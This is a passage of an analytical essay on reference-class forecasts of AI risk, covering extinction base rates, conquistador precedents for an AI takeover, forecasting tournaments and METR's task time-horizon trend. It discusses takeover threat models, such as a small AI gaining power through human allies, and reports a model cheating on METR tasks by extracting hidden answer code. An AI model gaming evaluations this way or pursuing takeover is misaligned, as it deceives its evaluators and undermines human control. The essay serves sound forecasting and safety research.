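
Suppose that the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through n years is then

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

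If the chance of extinction each year is p, the chance of n years without extinction falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians say that such a run excludes higher rates at the 95 per cent level, because it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening at any of them. For 200,000 years, 3/n is about 1 in 67,000 a year, or 0.15 per cent a century. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, since the record would look the same if the real rate were a thousand times lower.

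Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the same formula in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, with a looser threshold and a much stricter one. The table gives the highest annual risk consistent with each record, depending on how unlikely a run of luck one is prepared to accept. The middle column uses the 3/n rule.

| Record | 10% luck | 5% luck | One-in-a-million luck |
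|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (an older fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They then compared these ceilings with other classes, which amounts to a rival-class test. More than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, but calculating a rate from that share also requires knowing how long the species lasted. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Both rates are below the ceilings for our own species, so the sceptics' claim holds up well for natural hazards.

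### No one observes their own extinction

Only a species that has survived can examine its own record, so the class may fail the selection test. If a species always needed 200,000 years after its first members appeared to learn to date fossils, everyone who dated a fossil would find that their species had survived at least that long, even if nearly all such species went extinct sooner.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that this depends on whether science could have arrived early. Suppose that intelligent species typically die out after about 1,000 years, and that science takes a million years on average but can arrive at any time by luck. Very few species would then live to develop science, and nearly all of those would do so within their first few thousand years. Our own record is much longer than that, so we are probably not lucky survivors of a high extinction rate. Even in the worst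 version of this model, the upper bound rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The objection does succeed if science always takes the same time to develop. But if the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, a species would have only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting the required 200,000 years. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, which doesn't match its formula.) Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask why someone who accepts that much luck in survival should rule out science starting early by luck. They mention that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things were widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is evidence that the timing could vary, although making art takes far less scientific knowledge than dating fossils.

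A holdout test on humanity would be worthless here, because anyone alive to run it would find that humanity had survived. The record of other mammals is a useful check because people can count those extinctions.

### Why the ceiling doesn't cover AI

The calculation assumes that the risk has not risen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore limit their result to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history. For a new hazard, the count of years has to start when the hazard appeared. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the ceiling on their annual risk is 3/81, or nearly 4 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring. An AI system able to overpower humanity presumably does not exist yet, so n is zero and the record sets no upper limit on the risk.

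The Neanderthals show why a long record of survival can't be used to estimate the risk from a new kind of threat. Their line split from ours nearly 600,000 years ago. After half a million years, a Neanderthal statistician could have used that record to put the annual risk of extinction below 1 in 170,000. The estimate would have been correct for volcanoes and ice ages, but the record included no competitor like the modern humans who then spread into Europe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction.

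*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, gives reasons for optimism that don't depend on the historical record. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and people would have to fail to learn about it and respond. These are claims about causes, so we can ask whether they apply to AI. Living on every continent protects people very well against a volcano, but it may help less against an AI opponent that can also learn and respond.

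### Humans and gorillas

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of a world that contained machines much more intelligent than they are.

Used as a forecast, the gorilla comparison puts AI in the class "more capable species that met less capable ones". Gorillas are a convenient example because they have done badly. A list of all the animals that live near people would also include rats, pigeons and cockroaches, which are far less intelligent than gorillas and have done very well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that species with large bodies and long generations sometimes have a higher risk of extinction, and gorillas have both. Humans also have long generations,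 but they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which lowers their risk. Extinction risk therefore varies across the full list, and intelligence explains only part of the variation.

The comparison is stronger on control. Rats thrive in cities, but they have no say in whether people poison them. No other species can overrule humans, however well it is doing. But humans are the more capable side in all of these thousands of cases, so the class only shows how one dominant species behaved, and a second might behave differently.

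We can use the cause test to judge whether AI would do so. People took the gorillas' forests because evolution had given them appetites that made them want farmland, timber and meat, but an AI system has no such ancestry. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many of the papers cast people and machines as rivals, a habit they trace back to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. One paper expected AI to acquire motives once it became aware of its "own mortality".

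Their criticism works well against a forecast that simply gives AI human ambitions, but less well against the argument, made by Bostrom and others, that an AI would seek resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. Such an AI could harm humans without hostility, just as most people who clear a forest have nothing against the gorillas in it. But the strength of the argument doesn't depend on the comparison with gorillas.

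Gorillas also didn't design humans, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and can test them before giving them any power. AI therefore differs from every case in the reference class in a way that matters for control. Russell uses the comparison to argue for designing machines differently and does not treat the outcome as settled.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three early sixteenth-century campaigns in which both sides were human. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people by 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized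 strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explains that he was arguing against a simple model of military takeover, in which an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors won even though they had a tiny fraction of their enemies' resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves. Kokotajlo concluded only that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think.

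How he chose the cases hardly matters for that conclusion, because a single real example refutes the claim that a small force can never conquer a large one. But someone who argues that AI will probably take over needs to know how often small forces failed.

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked only the successes. He argued that three such conquests from one corner of Europe in one generation could hardly be luck, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also hadn't heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted a third case from the other two, then looked for one and found it. This resembles a holdout test, but a search for another successful conqueror won't turn up those who failed.

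Some attempts at conquest failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that tried to arrest Cortés in Mexico, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived. Matthew Barnett commented on the essay that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Another comment mentions Japan, which faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s and modernised without being conquered. A proper list would start from every expedition that set out to conquer a larger society, and nobody in this discussion had compiled one.

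Barnett's main objection was that European diseases had destroyed the American empires, and that technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war, and within a few years it had killed 60 to 90 per cent of the population. On this account, the lesson for AI would be about engineered pandemics rather than clever strategy.

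Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He argued that even the loss of 90 per cent of the population would only have reduced the odds against the Spanish from perhaps 10,000:1 to 1,000:1, so something else must explain why they won. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people is much more than 90 per cent weaker, because nobody is left to give orders or carry them out. He also noted that Afonso had mostly captured ports. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

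Kokotajlo attributed Cortés's success to a moderate lead in technology combined with greater skill and experience in strategy and diplomacy. An AI might well have both. But Cortés also relied on native allies, who hated Aztec rule and whom the Spanish later betrayed. He had at least 80,000 of them in the final assault on the Aztec capital, alongside about 1,000 Spaniards. Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover might begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its rulers. The conquest is a more plausible precedent for that than for a war between humans and robots.

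None of the three cases can show whether an AI would want to conquer anything. Cortés was so determined to conquer that he went without permission and destroyed his own ships to stop his men from leaving. His success is evidence about what a small force can do when it is determined from the start.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasters estimating these risks therefore had no satisfactory reference class to start from. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions, and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Over four stages, they forecast first alone and then in teams, and they could win prizes for persuasive written reasons.

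A forecast for 2100 can't be scored for decades, and no one would survive to reward a correct forecast of extinction. So for the long-range questions, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The table shows the final probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
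| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median is about eight times lower, but still higher than humanity's record of survival would suggest. By the 3/n rule, that record puts the risk from all natural hazards together at no more than about 0.12 per cent between 2022 and 2100. The typical superforecaster put the risk from AI alone at three times that limit, and so must have thought that AI was a new danger.

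Base rates seem to have played a larger part in the forecasts about disease than in those about AI. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that centuries of data on natural plagues give a base rate of about 25 per cent a century. A forecaster could start there and subtract something for modern medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, looked at the written reasons for the AI forecasts and found no quantitative models behind them. The reasons included speculation that an AI might talk operators into handing over critical systems, or that it might prefer to look for resources in space.

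Superforecasters did have one reference class in mind, which was past promises about AI. One of them later recalled that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. That class is relevant to when powerful AI will arrive, but has little to do with whether it would be dangerous. The superforecasters also had inside-view reasons, such as the practical difficulty of killing millions of people in remote places when an AI would gain almost nothing by it. This difficulty is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than a takeover, but a takeover could still happen.

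The exact numbers deserve little weight. A comment on the Institute's results includes a figure from the full report about members of the public who answered similar questions. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed the wording and the examples. The AI experts had read a list of earlier estimates on which 5 per cent appeared four times. According to the comment, this may have pulled their answers towards 5 per cent, but nobody tested this.

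### How the short-term questions turned out

The tournament also included questions with nearer dates, and 38 of the 172 had an answer by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
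| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If they were applying a base rate of disappointment, it made their forecasts less accurate here, as it would have on the Institute's later expert panel. But they were not too cautious about technology in general. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, and their accuracy over all 38 questions was nearly the same. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

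Accuracy up to 2025 doesn't identify the better forecasters for 2100, so it doesn't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. The Institute checked whether people who did well on the short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero.

The mistakes about AI progress matter in a more limited way. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction when the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070. Anyone who shares their other views but now expects AGI sooner should raise the estimate too. Four times their original 0.38 per cent is only about half the experts' median, so most of the remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do.

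Waiting won't settle that disagreement. As Alexander points out, survival until 2100 would hardly count against the people who said 3 per cent. If someone thought both groups equally likely to be right and took their medians as the two hypotheses, survival would raise the superforecasters' chance of being right only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

### Why the two sides still disagree

Four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this is puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but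 not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

There may also be more mundane reasons. Participants complained afterwards that the organisers had spread the discussion over dozens of questions and that some team members had put in little effort. One participant recalled a team-mate who thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study, an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. "Existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction, so these figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's.

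The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, on average. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

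So the sceptics also thought that AI could do harm. Much of the dispute was about how fast the world can change, and the Institute traced part of it to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. A person's worldview probably includes a sense of which past events are normal. Someone who starts from the slow pace of most historical change and someone who starts from the extinction of the Neanderthals can read the same news about AI for years without their views getting closer.

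### Does extinction have a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a reliable theory, or by offering a personal judgement backed by a good track record. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

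Narayanan and Kapoor write that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", although they add that this lack of precedent is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Past car accidents are a good enough guide for insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20 per cent with the choice of data. A country leaving the eurozone is a harder case, but forecasters can still compare it with other broken agreements. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

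This agrees with what the tests show about gorillas and conquistadors, though "no reference class" is too strong. Many reference classes exist, and some support limited claims, such as Kokotajlo's, but none is close enough to AI to give a rate.

Theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Astronomers have no past case of an asteroid causing human extinction, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. They can then use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects observed AI failures with losing control of a far more capable system.

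A forecaster's track record doesn't help either, because very small probabilities are almost impossible to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that they report 1 per cent for anything less likely than that. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, that the first is better. A superforecaster's good results on elections therefore provide very little evidence about whether a forecast of 0.38 per cent should have been 0.0038 per cent.

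They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide any. They still list the essay as foundational on their website.

### Can policy do without an estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, but the reader wanted policies that would also work if it were high.

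*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy. It argues that numbers let people check afterwards who has been right about AI progress, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and verbal predictions. The first point is a good argument for forecasts about next year's systems, but a weak one for forecasts of extinction, which are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to.

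A better reason for wanting an estimate is that governments have to decide on safety measures with or without one. A minister who refuses to pay for a measure is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. The minister can calculate the probability of disaster above which the measure is worth paying for, even if the actual probability is unknown. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI could cause a disaster costing $100 trillion. A testing programme that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth the money if the probability of the disaster is above 0.1 per cent. A halt to development that costs $5 trillion and removes half the risk is worth it only if the probability is above 10 per cent.

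Someone who puts the risk at 0.38 per cent and someone who puts it at 3 per cent would both pay for the tests and reject the halt, so they could leave their disagreement unresolved. It would matter for a measure with a threshold of 1 or 2 per cent, and in that case Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the minister could not justify the choice by pointing to a base rate. The method also fails if extinction counts as an infinite loss, because any probability above zero would then justify any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

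Another of their readers noticed that nobody can estimate the risk from AI without any safety work, the way an astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. Companies make their AI systems more controllable in the ordinary course of selling them, so there is no clear case of AI development without safety work. A forecast of 3 per cent therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. A minister who reads it as the risk of doing nothing may cut precautions that the forecaster assumed would stay in place.

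## Forecasts that extend a trend line

Researchers have records of what successive AI models could do, although they have no past AI takeovers to count. The best-known record is the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models and estimates each one's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart with Moore's law and raises the question of what would follow if the chart's curve also kept climbing.

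Extending the curve fits the standard form of a reference class forecast, though it doesn't look like one. X is a future model, K is the leading models since 2019, and O is "its time horizon was close to a line that doubles every seven months". The forecaster assumes that future models will come from the same process as past ones. The tasks form a second reference class. Each point on the chart summarises how a model did on METR's tasks, so anyone who uses the line to predict what AI will do in a real job assumes that the job is like those tasks.

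### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks of three kinds. Sixty-six are short tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, that take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97 are software problems that take between a minute and 30 hours; fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, for example, takes nine minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program can score all of them.

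METR timed professionals with about five years' experience as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the time instead.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

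p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With β = 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

Finally, they plotted the horizons against release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On average, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this rate more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the horizons together.

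A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. In a note from METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors lists this confusion among the common misreadings and adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire, so an employee who already knew the project would often need less time.

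### How the choice of models changes the date

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours. They chose that length partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. Their central estimate for when AI could do such tasks was mid-2029. The paper gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2030 in one place and mid-2028 to mid-2031 in another. With a trend line fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025, the date could be 2027 or even late 2026.

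In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurements with 228 tasks. The leading model was then Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times as long, so reaching it would take just under five doublings. The forecast date for a one-month horizon depends on which models one uses to calculate the doubling time.

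| Models used | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

All three forecasts start from the same point and assume steady exponential growth, yet the first and last dates are 17 months apart.

These dates show how sensitive the method is and are not predictions, because METR has since corrected the data. In March, METR (2026) explained that its software had wrongly penalised large values of β, which made the fitted curves too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task. Fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Starting 20 per cent lower would delay the dates in the table by one to two months. The doubling times should also lengthen somewhat, because the fix affected older models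 less.

Someone who starts the line in 2024 because the points look steeper from there has used the outcome to choose the members of the reference class, which fails the selection test. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own short trend because it contained only seven leading models. Short trends are also noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

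Still, the faster rate does not rest on hindsight alone, because Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, and later models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept up the faster pace. The long trend also has a weakness, since METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and had to reuse the old figures.

### How the choice of tasks changes the rate

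For its January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

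Some increases in time horizon may also be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models and finds that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at under 4 minutes and passes through this easier range, which could explain some of its speed. Future models will not have the same advantage unless there is a similar range among tasks longer than those METR has tried.

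Errors in the human times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic timing error could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

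### Tidy tasks, messy tasks and reliability

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, so the subdivision test should start by splitting them by messiness. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 signs of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or the situation changes while the model is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

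Requiring more reliability had much the same effect. The horizon for 80 per cent success was 4 to 6 times shorter than the usual one but grew at almost exactly the same rate, doubling every 204 days. Even at the same growth rate, a shorter horizon changes the forecast. A horizon 5 times shorter needs 2.3 more doublings to reach any given length, which takes about 16 months at the long-run rate.

Who is timed matters in the same way. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. A company forecasting when AI will match its experienced staff should therefore add two to four doublings to the forecast.

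The tracker lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length alone therefore explains little, and in Salmon's terms "two-hour tasks" is not a homogeneous class. Some other feature separates the tasks GPT-5 always completed from those it always failed, and a forecaster who knew that feature could do much better than giving every task a 50 per cent chance.

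One candidate is whether the work requires judgement. METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), bear on this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks involving judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

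These are only two tasks, but they are a problem for extending the line to research as a whole. If every attempt at a kind of work fails, there is no slope to extend yet. Tidy and messy tasks had similar slopes, but a program could score all of those tasks, and that result may not carry over to work that only an expert can judge.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how one scores the attempts in which it cheated.

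| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. By the first figure, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost four doublings short of a working month, while by the last it had passed that mark two years ahead of the long-run trend.

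An employer who wants the work done properly has good reason to use the first rule, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids both mistakes but removes all the data for several of the long tasks. That is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

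### Did the 2025 trend predict 2026?

A holdout test can start from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every 207 days gives about 5 hours for February 2026. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a doubling time of 143 days from models released in 2024, which gives nearly 8 hours. In November 2025, METR still called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, an "on-trend improvement". METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

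This result is good evidence against forecasts that growth would stop, but it can't establish how fast the horizon is growing. It appears to favor the faster trend, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which puts the slower trend at its edge. The set of tasks had also changed since 2025.

A later date would have been a better test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a forecast for the end of 2026, made when the leading model, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and the author chose a median of 24 to allow for a faster rate. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within two and a half months. But when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure time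 horizons above 16 hours. Both predictions were above that limit, so nobody could check them on the tasks that had produced the trend.

METR had too few long tasks. Its January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and people had been timed completing only 5 of them. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said they had made only enough tasks to get acceptable error bars. By February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

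Near the limit, a model can get a lower horizon estimate by succeeding at more tasks. In METR's March analysis, Opus 4.6's horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, because without those few surprising failures the fitted curve could drop more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower it by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR was very unsure of that figure.

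The longer tasks that METR added in November should help with future models, but they can't fully settle the old predictions, because replacing tasks changes the rate, as it did in January.

### Should the line continue?

The best argument for extending the line is how regular it has been. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew about 3,300-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, through several changes in how companies build models. Kwa and colleagues excluded the shortest tasks, fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019 when extended backwards. They also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, with a doubling time of around 70 days. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that a single curve fits another set of tasks well, though language models estimated how long those tasks would take humans.

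METR prefers an exponential to a straight line or a hyperbola because the exponential fits better, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. Fitting an S-curve to such data can give very different ceilings after tiny changes in the data points. The good fit so far therefore can't show whether or when a slowdown is coming.

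Moore's law is famous because it lasted for more than 50 years, so choosing it as a precedent fails the selection test. Henry Adams also extended a technological trend, in coal extraction, and his forecast failed. To estimate a base rate, a forecaster would need a list of such trends compiled without knowing how long each one lasted.

The cause test is more useful. Companies improve AI models with more computing power, better algorithms and, increasingly, help from AI in the research. The trend line should continue if the combined effect of these inputs keeps growing as it has. Kwa and colleagues thought automating research would probably speed up the trend, but that growth in computing power could slow down.

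The first of these changes may already have begun. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR investigation at Anthropic found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. That figure comes from an index of benchmarks, not from time horizons, and it depends on which models one includes. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

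Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion. If AI is now doing much of the work of improving AI, future models will come from a somewhat different process than the models of 2019 to 2023. The long-run trend line would then be a poor guide, even though it is fitted to the most data, and the direction of its error would depend on whether computing power keeps up.

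Critics of the chart mostly object to the tasks. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejected measuring a task's difficulty for a machine by how long it takes a person. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks partly support him, but he goes too far, because models do succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains of unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of people. Few of the tasks punish mistakes, for instance, and none involves working with or against anyone else. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences from real work. The differences lower the level of performance to expect in real work, but they change the rate of improvement only if AI is also improving more slowly at the parts that METR left out.

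Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares extensions of the METR trend with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in the companies' own work. The tasks that AI could handle there were far shorter than the trend implies. The length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October. If this continues, separating test tasks from real work changes the trend's slope as well as its level, unlike dividing METR's own tasks by messiness.

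But four months is a short time for measuring a slope. Even at the fastest rate in METR's January table, the horizon would have doubled only 1.4 times between June and October, so a noisy measurement at either end could explain much of the gap. OpenAI and Google could settle more of this by publishing the same measurements for another year or two without changing which tasks they count.

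## A forecast of AGI that states its reference classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson (2021) estimated how soon AGI might arrive without using anything that trend lines like METR's measure. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually taken to have begun, and who learns each year only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

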